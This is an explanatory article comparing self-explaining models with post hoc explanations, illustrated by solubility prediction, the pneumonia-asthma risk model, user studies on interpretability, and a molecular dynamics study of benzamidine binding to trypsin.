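# Self-explaining models and post hoc explanation: how each works and how the choice depends on the task

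## Two routes to understanding a model's prediction

In machine learning, a model is a calculation that takes measurements of something and returns a prediction about it. People who have to act on a prediction often want to know why the model made it, and there are two broad ways to find out. One is to build a self-explaining model, whose calculation an expert can follow from inputs to output. The other is to take any model that predicts well and then use a separate method to produce an account of its behaviour, called a post hoc explanation.

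A model can score well on test data for a bad reason, so its predictions still need explaining. Wellawatte, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models*, cite neural networks that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark and others that diagnosed COVID-19 from the font on the medical images.

Solubility, the amount of a substance that will dissolve in water, is a simple example because chemists have predicted it by both routes. It also matters in drug development. *Physics-Based Solubility Prediction for Organic Molecules* (Fowles, Connaughton and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 70% of drug candidates in development have solubility problems.

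### Solubility from a weighted sum

The General Solubility Equation, which Jain and Yalkowsky revised into its present form, is short enough to work out by hand:

log S = 0.5 − log P − 0.01 × (T − 25)

S is the solubility in moles per litre, and T is the melting point in degrees Celsius. P measures how much more readily the compound dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. The equation is a weighted sum of a constant and two measured properties. These properties are its features, the inputs that a model uses.

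For a compound that melts at 125 °C and has a log P of 2, the melting term subtracts 1 from the constant 0.5 and the log P term subtracts 2, so log S is −2.5, or about 0.003 moles per litre. Each unit on this scale is a factor of ten. As Fowles and colleagues explain, the melting term reflects the energy needed to melt the solid, and the log P term reflects how the resulting liquid mixes with water. So the compound has low solubility in water mainly because it dissolves better in oil (a factor of 100), and to a lesser degree because its crystal is hard to break up (a factor of 10). This explanation comes directly from the calculation, with no extra method.

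The weights in this equation come from a thermodynamic argument, but in most models they come from data. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input measurement, given some parameters. Training, or fitting, is the procedure that fixes those parameters from past measurements. Delaney's ESOL model is related to the General Solubility Equation and has similar accuracy, but it is trained. It uses nine features that a computer can work out from a molecule's structure, and Delaney fitted it to 2,874 measured solubilities. Researchers have also fitted the General Solubility Equation's weights to solubility data and got values close to the theoretical ones, which gives some support to the chemist's reading of the equation.

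*Data-Driven Critical Evaluation of the General Solubility Equation* (Bertsch-Aguilar, Quirós and colleagues, 2026) tested the equation on 2,740 mostly drug-like compounds, using only experimental melting points and log P values. About 64% of the equation's predictions fell within one log unit, or a factor of ten, of the measured solubility. For comparison, different laboratories' measurements of the same compound can differ by 0.5 to 1 log unit. The other 36% of predictions were further off and tended to be too high.

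### Solubility from a neural network

A neural network also computes weighted sums, but a great many of them. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes it as a collection of neurons in successive layers, where each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before, typically forms a weighted sum of them, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts all the weights by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to a correction for each weight. A 1991 network for predicting solubility had 18 neurons, while typical deep learning models now have thousands or millions of fitted parameters.

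Wellawatte and colleagues used a database of roughly 10,000 compounds to train a recurrent neural network, which processes its input as a sequence, to predict solubility. Every step in the network is simple arithmetic, and anyone with the file can inspect every weight. But no weight represents the crystal or a preference for oil, and the effect of any one weight depends on many others. The model is therefore opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its calculation in practice, even if its code and weights are public.

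To explain the network's predictions from outside, the group generated many close variants of a molecule, ran the network on all of them, and looked for small structural changes that shifted the predicted solubility. Changes to an ester group and to other atoms besides carbon and hydrogen affected the prediction. The group also fitted a simple linear model to the network's predictions for molecules similar to a chosen one. In that fit, carboxylic acid groups were associated with higher predicted solubility, and an accompanying text explained that such a group "is highly polar and can form hydrogen bonds with water molecules".

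The chemistry in that sentence is right, but the part about hydrogen bonds is background knowledge that the written explanation adds. The fit shows that the network's output rises when the group is present. It gives no evidence that the network computes anything corresponding to a hydrogen bond. In the General Solubility Equation, the same three terms give both the prediction and its physical interpretation, whereas someone has to argue that a physical interpretation of the network matches its arithmetic.

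It is unclear whether the network is more accurate than the equation. According to Bertsch-Aguilar and colleagues, the best machine learning models have lower errors on their own benchmarks than the equation has. They report typical errors of 0.36 to 0.95 log units for recent models and 0.25 to 0.80 for the equation in earlier studies, but caution that these figures are not directly comparable. Each learned model was used within a particular range of molecules, and performance drops substantially outside it. The equation needs no training data, only a melting point and a log P.

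### Three criteria, and which route affects them

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, sort interpretation methods by the stage at which they are used. In model-based interpretation, practitioners choose and fit a model that readily gives insight into the relationships it has learned. Post hoc interpretation extracts information from a model that is already trained, without changing it. They also propose three criteria for judging both kinds of method.

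Predictive accuracy is how closely the model's predictions match the data. Descriptive accuracy, which other authors call faithfulness, is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they have chosen.

A model's prediction can be wrong, and so can the explanation of it, which is why the two accuracies are measured separately. Suppose the General Solubility Equation is wrong by a factor of 50 about some drug. Its descriptive accuracy is unaffected, since the three terms are exactly what the model computed, and the chemist can see how they produced the wrong number. Now suppose the neural network gets the same drug right, but the linear model fitted to explain that prediction matches the network poorly. The chemist then has a false idea of what produced the correct prediction. Murdoch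 and colleagues advise maximising both accuracies, and checking an interpretation by outside means, such as a further experiment, when either is low.

They add that an average score is not enough to establish predictive accuracy. The test cases have to resemble the cases of interest, and errors concentrated in one group can be a problem even when the average looks fine. For example, the derivation of the solubility equation assumes an electrically neutral solute, so its accuracy on neutral compounds is a poor guide to its accuracy on a drug that carries a charge at the acidity of the gut.

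Building a self-explaining model raises descriptive accuracy but can lower predictive accuracy, because it generally means using a simpler model. If the real relationship is simple in the way the model assumes, however, the restriction can also improve predictive accuracy. Post hoc methods are applied after training, so they don't change predictive accuracy and can improve only descriptive accuracy and relevancy.

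Wellawatte and colleagues present post hoc explanation as a way to avoid the trade-off by first fitting an accurate model and then explaining it. This seems to shift the risk from the prediction to the explanation. The network keeps its accuracy, but the explanation only approximates the network, and someone has to check how well the two agree. Their list of desirable attributes for explanations includes agreement with the underlying model, and they note that an explanation's correctness depends strongly on that model's accuracy.

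Relevancy depends on who is asking, and an opaque model's explanation can sometimes be more useful. A medicinal chemist who wants a more soluble drug learns from the equation that the melting point is too high, but not which atoms to change, and a molecule that nobody has made yet has no measured melting point. The network's explanation, that altering the ester group shifts the prediction, gives the chemist a change to try in the laboratory. Someone asking why the compound dissolves so badly might well prefer the equation. Murdoch and colleagues make a similar point about genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model.

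Interpretation methods describe the relationships a model has learned but cannot establish whether they are causal, even when an explanation scores highly on all three criteria. If most of the soluble compounds in a database happened to share a fragment that has no effect on solubility, a faithful explanation would show that fragment as important.

### What counts as an explanation

So far we have used "explanation" loosely, to mean something like an answer to "why this number?". Montavon and colleagues define it more narrowly and distinguish it from interpretation. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of (images or text, for example, but not a list of undocumented input features). An explanation is the collection of features in that domain that contributed to the decision for a given example, often with a score for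 how much each contributed.

For solubility, an interpretation of the concept "soluble" might be a typical molecule that the network predicts to be highly soluble. An explanation would concern one molecule and mark the atoms that pushed its prediction up or down. Montavon and colleagues have post hoc methods in mind, but their definition of an explanation fits the weighted sum equally well. For the compound above, the explanation is −2 from log P and −1 from the melting point. *What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?* uses both routes to score each atom. For a linear solubility model with 512 structural features, the scores come from the weights themselves. For a neural network, they come from post hoc methods, one of them based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features. A picture of a molecule with coloured atoms therefore does not show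 whether the colours are the model's own arithmetic or an estimate of it.

An explanation in this sense also differs from a reason to trust the model. *Explaining Predictions*, a chapter in White's textbook *Deep Learning for Molecules and Materials* (2022), uses Miller's distinction between explanation and justification. A justification is evidence that a decision is good, such as a low test error. The figure of 64% within one log unit justifies using the solubility equation but doesn't explain any individual prediction.

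The same chapter defines self-explaining models broadly, as those built so that an expert can look at the output and connect it with the features by reasoning. Its example is molecular dynamics, a simulation that uses the forces between atoms to compute how they move. An expert can examine the simulated motion and explain why, for instance, the simulation predicts that a drug will bind to a protein.

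Counting a molecular dynamics simulation as self-explaining fits awkwardly with the idea that such models are simple. Murdoch and colleagues expect model-based methods to use simpler models. Wellawatte and colleagues, including White, describe a self-explaining model as one that is intrinsically interpretable to an expert, and their examples are linear regression and decision trees. Nobody could carry out a molecular dynamics simulation by hand. If it explains itself, it must be because the expert recognises what its quantities mean, not because there are few of them. Whether that is enough depends on what the expert is trying to explain.

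### The words vary

The same terms mean different things in different papers. Murdoch and colleagues treat "interpretable", "explainable", "intelligible" and "transparent" machine learning as synonyms. Wellawatte and colleagues call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one, meant to clarify how the model reaches its decisions. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, uses "self-explaining" for a system that outputs both a decision and an explanation of that decision. Such a system could be entirely opaque inside, so Elton's term covers models that White's excludes.

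Gambhir and colleagues draw the sharpest distinction between interpretability and explainability, for models used in physics. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and whether a person can understand, or at least approximate, how it gets from input to output. Explainability concerns the model's scientific content, and whether a person can connect what it does with existing knowledge of the subject. Either property can come from the model's design or from later analysis, so this distinction does not correspond to the one between self-explaining models and post hoc explanation.

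The solubility equation shows why someone might want both words, "interpretable" and "explainable". If the sign of its melting term were flipped, the equation would be just as interpretable, since anyone could still add up its three terms. But it would now predict that compounds with higher melting points dissolve better, other things being equal. A chemist could not reconcile that with what it takes to break up a crystal, so the equation would lose its link to domain knowledge. Simulations tend to have the opposite problem. Gambhir and colleagues count a detailed cosmological simulation built on Newtonian gravity as fully explainable, but note that first-principles models are often complex and hard to interpret. White's molecular dynamics example seems to be of this kind.

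From here on, "self-explaining model" means a model whose calculation an expert can follow from inputs to output, even if a paper uses another term for it, commonly "inherently interpretable", "intrinsically interpretable" or "model-based". "Post hoc explanation" means an account of a trained model that a separate method produces, and "faithfulness" means how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. "Interpretability" and "explainability" appear only where an author's distinction between them matters.

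## What makes a model self-explaining to an expert

For a model to be self-explaining, four conditions have to hold:

- The features mean something in the expert's field.
- The expert can follow the steps from the features to the output.
- The account that the expert reads is the calculation itself, not an approximation of it.
- The expert has background theory against which to judge that account.

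For a chemist, the General Solubility Equation meets all four. A model that meets only three of them may explain very little.

### Features with a meaning

A model might predict a compound's solubility as y = 0.8a − 1.3b, where a and b are numbers that a neural network computes partway through its layers. If a is 2 and b is 1, anyone can check that y is 0.3. But a chemist still can't tell from the formula why the compound dissolves as it does, because neither a nor b corresponds to anything that chemists measure.

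Milder versions of this problem are common. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that preprocessing, the preparation of data before training, can change what an input means, including its unit. For example, after a modeller rescales melting points to an average of 0 and a spread of 1, the weight no longer gives the effect of one degree.

Good features can also make a simple model accurate. Murdoch and colleagues describe a project to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where clouds and ice look alike. The researchers worked with climate scientists to design three features, and a simple statistical classifier using these features agreed well with expert labels.

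What counts as meaningful depends on the field. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, Lamens and Bajorath (2026) argue that predictions about molecules should be explained in terms of molecular structure. Many models in drug design take a fingerprint as input, a long list that records which small patterns of atoms a molecule contains. Each entry has a definition, but a combination of entries may not correspond to any part of a molecule that a chemist would recognise.

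### Steps that a person can follow

Murdoch and colleagues describe three properties that make a calculation easier to follow. A sparse model has few nonzero parameters, so there is less to read. With a simulatable model, the intended reader can work through the entire decision process mentally for any input. A modular model has meaningful parts that the reader can interpret independently of the rest.

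Simulatability is the most demanding of these properties. One example is a model that predicts strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It consists of only seven if-then statements, derived from data on 12,586 patients, and has competitive accuracy. Retraining such a model can change its rules significantly, so although the list explains the model's predictions well, it is weaker evidence about what causes strokes.

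Decision trees, which classify each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a standard example of a simulatable model, but only while they are small. A tree with 12 levels of questions can contain 4,095 questions and 4,096 end points. A doctor can still follow the prediction for a single patient, because it uses only 12 of the questions. But the doctor can't see how the tree as a whole treats age, for example, because questions about age may occur in hundreds of places with different effects. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of transparent model types, limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

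The same paper also counts k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar stored cases, as transparent. This is a weaker sense of the word, because the reader knows exactly what the procedure is but gets no summary of how the features relate to the outcome.

### An account that is the calculation

When a model is a weighted sum, the terms are the model's own calculation. A decision tree that a researcher fits to a neural network's outputs is only a post hoc explanation, even if the tree is short, its features are meaningful and the reader is a specialist. The tree doesn't show where its predictions differ from the network's.

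There can be more than one exact account of the same predictions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) identifies several ways in which models that add up a separate curve for each feature can have different curves but give the same predictions. For example, if two features always have the same value, a model that gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives each a weight of 1. Both accounts are exact, but they differ on which feature matters. Real features are rarely identical, but many are strongly correlated, such as two blood tests of kidney function, and the data may then provide little basis for dividing the weight between them. The paper urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

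### Theory to judge it by

An expert who has followed a model's calculation still has to decide whether the relationships in it make sense. Gambhir and colleagues consider this usually harder, and find it relatively common that experts can follow a model's calculation but can't make sense of those relationships. For instance, physicists can inspect the patterns that an image network's layers respond to without being able to relate them to anything physical.

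In the mid-1990s, a US research project examined whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight types of model, training each on 9,847 hospital patients and testing it on another 4,352. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients.

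The reason came from a less accurate method that learned if-then rules. One example of such a rule, from *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), is to predict low risk if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above a threshold. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets the method also learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

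The pattern was in the data. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went directly to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk of death would have been much higher.

The team reasoned that if the rules had learned this pattern, the neural networks must have learned it too. They could correct the networks for asthma, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So the team chose logistic regression, a weighted sum converted to a probability, in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand. The rules showed exactly how the rule-based model made its predictions, but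 they were only strong evidence of what the networks had learned.

### The pneumonia model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer type of self-explaining model to the same 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. It uses 46 features of each patient, including age, medical history, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The model has a baseline, one curve or step for each feature, and ten terms for pairs of features. It adds these contributions and converts the total to a probability of death. A doctor can therefore examine the graph of each feature's contribution separately, which makes the model modular in Murdoch and colleagues' sense.

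The group compared it with logistic regression and with random forests and LogitBoost, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. They repeated the comparison on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They measured accuracy by AUC, which for the pneumonia task is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

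| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk by Caruana, describes the additive model as matching the best of those networks. The test set contained only 451 deaths, so some of the smaller gaps in the pneumonia column may be due to chance. Still, nothing here suggests that the self-explaining model was less accurate.

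The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk. A statistician with no medical knowledge could read that term, because the feature has a plain name, the graph is easy to follow, and the contribution is exactly what the model adds to the total. But the statistician would conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia and that asthmatic patients are good candidates for treatment at home. More test data from the same hospitals would not have corrected this, because asthmatic patients in that data would also have received intensive care, and the asthma term makes predictions on such data more accurate.

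A doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which is reason enough to suspect the pattern. A doctor who also knows how hospitals treat these patients can explain it. Ambrosino and colleagues had pointed out the underlying problem in 1995. Their database covered only patients admitted to hospital, so any model trained on it learned to predict who survives with hospital care. Using such a model to decide whom to send home assumes that patients who do well in hospital would do equally well outside it.

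Other parts of the model were harder to judge. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, which went unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit the terms if further investigation supported this. They were less sure about the curve for age, which jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. Background knowledge is enough to suggest these explanations but not to tell which is right. This seems to be a general weakness of the fourth condition, since an expert can probably find a plausible explanation for many wrong curves, and will look hardest at the ones that seem absurd.

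The heart rate term shows that even a familiar feature can mislead. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was zero. The database used zero when nobody had measured the value or when staff assumed it was normal, and it contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. A cardiologist who read the graph's axis literally would misread the graph. The researchers discovered the coding because of the graph's odd shape.

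Because the terms are separate, an expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. The repair may still leave part of the asthma pattern in the model, because wheezing is also a feature and may carry some of it. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of the curves causally, and note that some would change if they retrained the model with other features added or removed.

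The readmission model tests the second condition. It has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine carefully, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk and looked at the top six. For one high-risk patient, all six were drugs given during the last stay, several of them for cancer, and together they tripled the predicted odds of readmission. A doctor can make sense of those six terms, but a term as misleading as the asthma one could go unnoticed among the thousands of others until it affected a patient's care.

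This evidence comes from a case study by the people who built the model, and they knew about the asthma problem before they started. It shows that an informed reader can find such errors in a self-explaining model, but measuring how often readers do so requires experiments.

### Whether people understand transparent models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, with one exception in the first three experiments, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.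 In the two-feature version, the visible weights were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so it was easier to understand. But they did not follow their model's predictions more closely than participants who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. This matters because participants would have done better, on average, to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them.

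The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels.

Information overload seems to be the main reason for the disadvantage of visible weights. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it returned for participants who received no warning, but those warned about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms did about equally well with or without the weights. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

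The two-feature model arguably meets all four conditions even for a layperson. Bathrooms and floor area are familiar, the sum is short, the weights shown are the ones used in the calculation, and most people know that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is odd. So readers can have everything they need to catch a model's error and may still miss it. The participants were trying to estimate a price. The researchers were looking for a flaw, and they saw from the visible weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, so they designed the trap apartment around that.

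Checking a set of rules is harder than following a sum. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a robot must do and when. Researchers often describe such specifications as interpretable to humans. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but their own authors.

In their experiment, 62 adults each judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could obey it. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

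Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole reason, because accuracy did not differ significantly whether specifications were presented as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees, although participants tended to prefer the text. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation between familiarity and score was weak (0.28). These participants were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants also tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. When checking a safety rule, approving a faulty specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one.

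These specifications aren't predictive models, and people had to consider every plan that a rule allowed, which goes well beyond reading the rule. But there is a similar gap between reading the asthma rule, which anyone can do, and working out what would happen if a hospital acted on it.

Neither experiment tested specialists on a model from their own profession. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) comes closer. Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each assessed ten real lung cancer cases, first alone and then with a model's help. One task was to predict whether the disease would be brought under control, and the model for that task was a logistic regression. The physicians saw its predictions and a score for each feature's contribution. Their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65 and their sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified,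 from 0.72 to 0.87, though false positives also rose slightly. Specialists and non-specialists both gained in sensitivity.

This result is encouraging about the tool but gives little evidence that the physicians understood the model. They received the predictions and the scores together, so they may have improved just by deferring to the predictions of a more accurate model. Testing the fourth condition would require planting an error like the asthma rule in a model and counting how many specialists noticed it.

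Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation is no substitute for testing their comprehension. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood explanations of a model's output, and 25 of them reported a positive effect. Common measures included clinicians' ratings of clarity. One study in the review compared such self-assessments with actual comprehension and found that they often differed.

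### Calling a model "inherently" interpretable

Of the four conditions, only the third, that the account is the calculation itself rather than an approximation, depends on the model alone. The other three also depend on the reader. Features have meaning to people in some field, a calculation is short enough for somebody to follow, and the theory is one the expert knows. Murdoch and colleagues' definition of simulatability also refers to the human for whom the interpretation is intended.

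"Inherently interpretable" is therefore a fair description if it means that a model needs no second method to explain it, and so there is no risk of that method misrepresenting the model. The pneumonia team relied on this advantage when they chose logistic regression. But the phrase is misleading if it means that people will understand the model. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) defines interpretability relative to an observer's task and background knowledge, and calls the recipient's understanding "an empirical question". Siu and colleagues go further and recommend that researchers in their field stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently interpretable to humans.

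A more useful claim would specify the reader and what the reader can do with the model. For the two-feature apartment model, the evidence supports the claim that laypeople can predict its output better than that of the other versions, but not that they will notice when the model is wrong.

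## How a molecular dynamics simulation lets an expert explain its result

The apartment model was a short sum with two features, but a molecular dynamics simulation of one small molecule and one protein can have more than 100,000 coordinates and run for millions of steps. To explain why the simulation predicts that a drug binds, a chemist measures a few distances and energies in the simulated motion.

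Benzamidine is a small, positively charged molecule that blocks trypsin, a digestive enzyme that cuts up proteins. Buch, Giorgino and De Fabritiis simulated benzamidine drifting through water until it reached trypsin's binding pocket (*Complete reconstruction of an enzyme-inhibitor binding process by molecular dynamics simulations*, 2011).

### From a starting structure to a trajectory

A simulation begins with a list of atoms and their positions. Buch and colleagues took theirs from an X-ray crystal structure of trypsin with benzamidine in its pocket, then moved the benzamidine 35 Å away (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre). Crystal structures usually lack hydrogen atoms, so the modeller adds them and thereby decides which chemical groups carry an electric charge. The researchers surrounded the two molecules with 10,604 water molecules and added nine chloride ions to bring the total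 charge to zero. The resulting box measured about 70 × 63 × 80 Å and contained 35,060 atoms.

Next comes the force field, a formula that gives the energy U of the whole set of atoms from their positions. Buch and colleagues used standard force fields for the protein, the benzamidine and the water. Force fields of this type add up five kinds of term:

- Bonds: Σ k(r − r₀)². Each bond is a spring with a natural length r₀ and a stiffness k. At a typical stiffness of 300 kcal/mol per square ångström, stretching a bond by 0.1 Å costs 3 kcal/mol.
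- Angles: Σ k′(θ − θ₀)². A similar spring acts on the angle θ between two neighbouring bonds.
- Torsions: Σ ½V[1 + cos(nφ − γ)]. As one part of a molecule twists about a bond through the angle φ, the energy rises and falls n times per turn. V sets the height of the peaks and γ their position.
- Van der Waals: Σ 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]. Two atoms with no bond between them attract weakly at a short distance r and repel steeply once they touch. σ sets their size and ε the strength of the attraction.
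- Electrostatics: Σ 332 × q₁q₂/r. Opposite charges attract and like charges repel. Each atom has a fixed partial charge q, in units of the proton's charge, and the factor 332 gives the energy in kcal/mol when r is in ångströms.

The constants come from experiments and quantum calculations. For benzamidine, Buch and colleagues fitted the partial charges to an electric potential they had calculated from quantum mechanics. Because the springs never break, the simulation can show benzamidine binding to trypsin, but not trypsin cutting a protein.

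The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy, F = −dU/dx, and Newton's second law turns it into an acceleration, a = F/m. The Verlet algorithm then computes the atom's next position from its present position, its previous position and its acceleration:

x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Suppose a carbon atom moved from 1.0000 to 1.0100 Å during the last 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), and a force of 12 kcal/mol per ångström now acts on it. With no force, it would move the same distance in the next 2 femtoseconds and reach 1.0200 Å. The force adds 0.0017 Å, so it reaches 1.0217 Å instead. The program does this for all three coordinates of every atom, calculates the forces at the new positions, and repeats.

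The time step must be much shorter than the period of the fastest vibrations, which involve hydrogen. Buch and colleagues slowed these vibrations by shifting mass to the hydrogen atoms from their neighbours, which allowed steps of 4 femtoseconds. A run of 100 nanoseconds then takes 25 million steps. They submitted 500 runs from different starting arrangements to a network of volunteers' computers, and 495 reached full length. A run's trajectory is the record of all atom positions over time.

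### Measuring a trajectory

Each frame of this trajectory holds 105,180 numbers. The expert makes sense of them by reducing them to a few collective variables, each a single quantity computed from the positions of many atoms.

Buch and colleagues decided whether benzamidine had bound by measuring how far three of its carbon atoms were from their positions in the crystal structure. They counted it as bound when the root-mean-square deviation, the square root of the average squared distance, was below 2 Å. *Intriguing role of water in protein-ligand binding studied by neutron crystallography*, a later study of trypsin, used two other variables. One was the distance between the charged group on benzamidine and the charged group of aspartate 189, an amino acid at the bottom of the pocket. The other was an angle that shows which way benzamidine is facing.

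Hydrogen bonds need a definition too, because this type of force field has no separate term for them. They arise mostly from the partial charges. Mondal, Friesner and Berne (2014), in *Role of Desolvation in Thermodynamics and Kinetics of Ligand Binding*, used a 3 Å distance cutoff and a 20-degree angle cutoff. An expert can apply such a rule to every frame and report the fraction of frames in which a given bond exists.

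The same counting gives free energies. If p(x) is the share of time that the system spends at a value x of some collective variable, the free energy at that value is

G(x) = −RT ln p(x) + constant

where T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. At 298 K, RT is 0.59 kcal/mol, so the system visits an arrangement that is 3 kcal/mol lower about 160 times as often. A barrier is a range of x that the system rarely visits but has to cross.

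An expert can use these measurements to explain why a drug binds. Each statement in the explanation is based on some part of the simulation's output, and the expert can test it by making a change to the simulation that could prove it wrong.

| Statement | Output it rests on | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite charges hold the drug in the pocket | Distance between the charged groups, frame by frame | Remove the charge on the protein's side |
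| Certain amino acids guide the drug in | Hydrogen bonds in the frames just before binding | Mutate them and compare how fast the drug binds |
| Water in the pocket slows the drug's entry | Free energy and number of waters at each distance | Replace the water molecules with a smooth medium |
| The drug binds with a certain strength | Free energy difference between bound and unbound | Repeat with longer runs or another force field |

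### Why benzamidine binds to trypsin

Benzamidine reached the pocket in 187 of the 495 runs, or 37%. It arrived within 10 to 15 nanoseconds in some runs and only after 90 in others. Benzamidine was still wandering in most of the other runs when they ended, so the 37% depends on the length of the runs and doesn't measure how strongly benzamidine binds.

A chemist would start the explanation with charge. Benzamidine has a charge of +1, and when bound it sits right against aspartate 189, which has a charge of −1. By the electrostatic formula above, the attraction between two such charges 4 Å apart has an energy of 83 kcal/mol. The measured free energy of binding is only −6.2 kcal/mol, because before binding both groups were surrounded by water, which also attracts them. So the chemist can say that the charges matter, but should be cautious about saying how much of the binding free energy is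 due to them.

Free energy perturbation can test this. It turns one chemical group into another in small steps, by gradually changing the constants in the force field, and adds up the free energy cost. The modeller does this twice, once with the drug in the pocket and once without it:

ΔΔG = ΔG(change with drug bound) − ΔG(same change with pocket free)

A positive ΔΔG means that the change weakens binding. The 2020 review *Thermodynamics and Kinetics of Drug-Target Binding by Molecular Simulation* dates the first calculation of relative free energies for biomolecules to 1986. That calculation compared the binding of two benzamidine inhibitors to trypsin, and the binding of benzamidine to normal and mutant trypsin. The results agreed with experiment.

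The method has limited resolution, though. In a large trial the review describes, covering 200 drug-like molecules and ten proteins, the error was below 1.5 kcal/mol for 81% of 330 such changes. An error of that size corresponds to a factor of about 13 in binding strength. Removing a full charge should have an effect well above that, but an explanation based on one weak contact may not be testable this way.

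Next, the path. To find it, Buch and colleagues built Markov state models, which divide the positions of benzamidine into cells and estimate from the trajectories the probability of moving from each cell to every other one within a fixed time. The resulting map has four places where benzamidine tends to stay:

- a region of first contact with the protein, about 1 kcal/mol deep
- a spot where it stacks flat against two ring-shaped side chains, 2.5 kcal/mol deep
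- a site near the pocket where it forms hydrogen bonds, 3 kcal/mol deep
- the pocket itself, 6 kcal/mol deep

From the stacking spot, benzamidine is more likely to return to the site near the pocket than to enter the pocket directly. It mostly enters from that nearby site, over a barrier of 1.5 kcal/mol, and this is the slowest step. On the way it seems to roll across the surface of the protein, making brief hydrogen bonds with histidine 57 and serine 210 and then with serine 214. The vast majority of binding runs included at least the contact with serine 214.

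A chemist would not have learned this from the crystal structure, which shows only benzamidine already bound. But this claim is less certain than the one about charge, because a contact that occurs in most runs may help benzamidine bind or may just lie along its path. Buch and colleagues propose mutating these amino acids to see whether the speed of binding changes.

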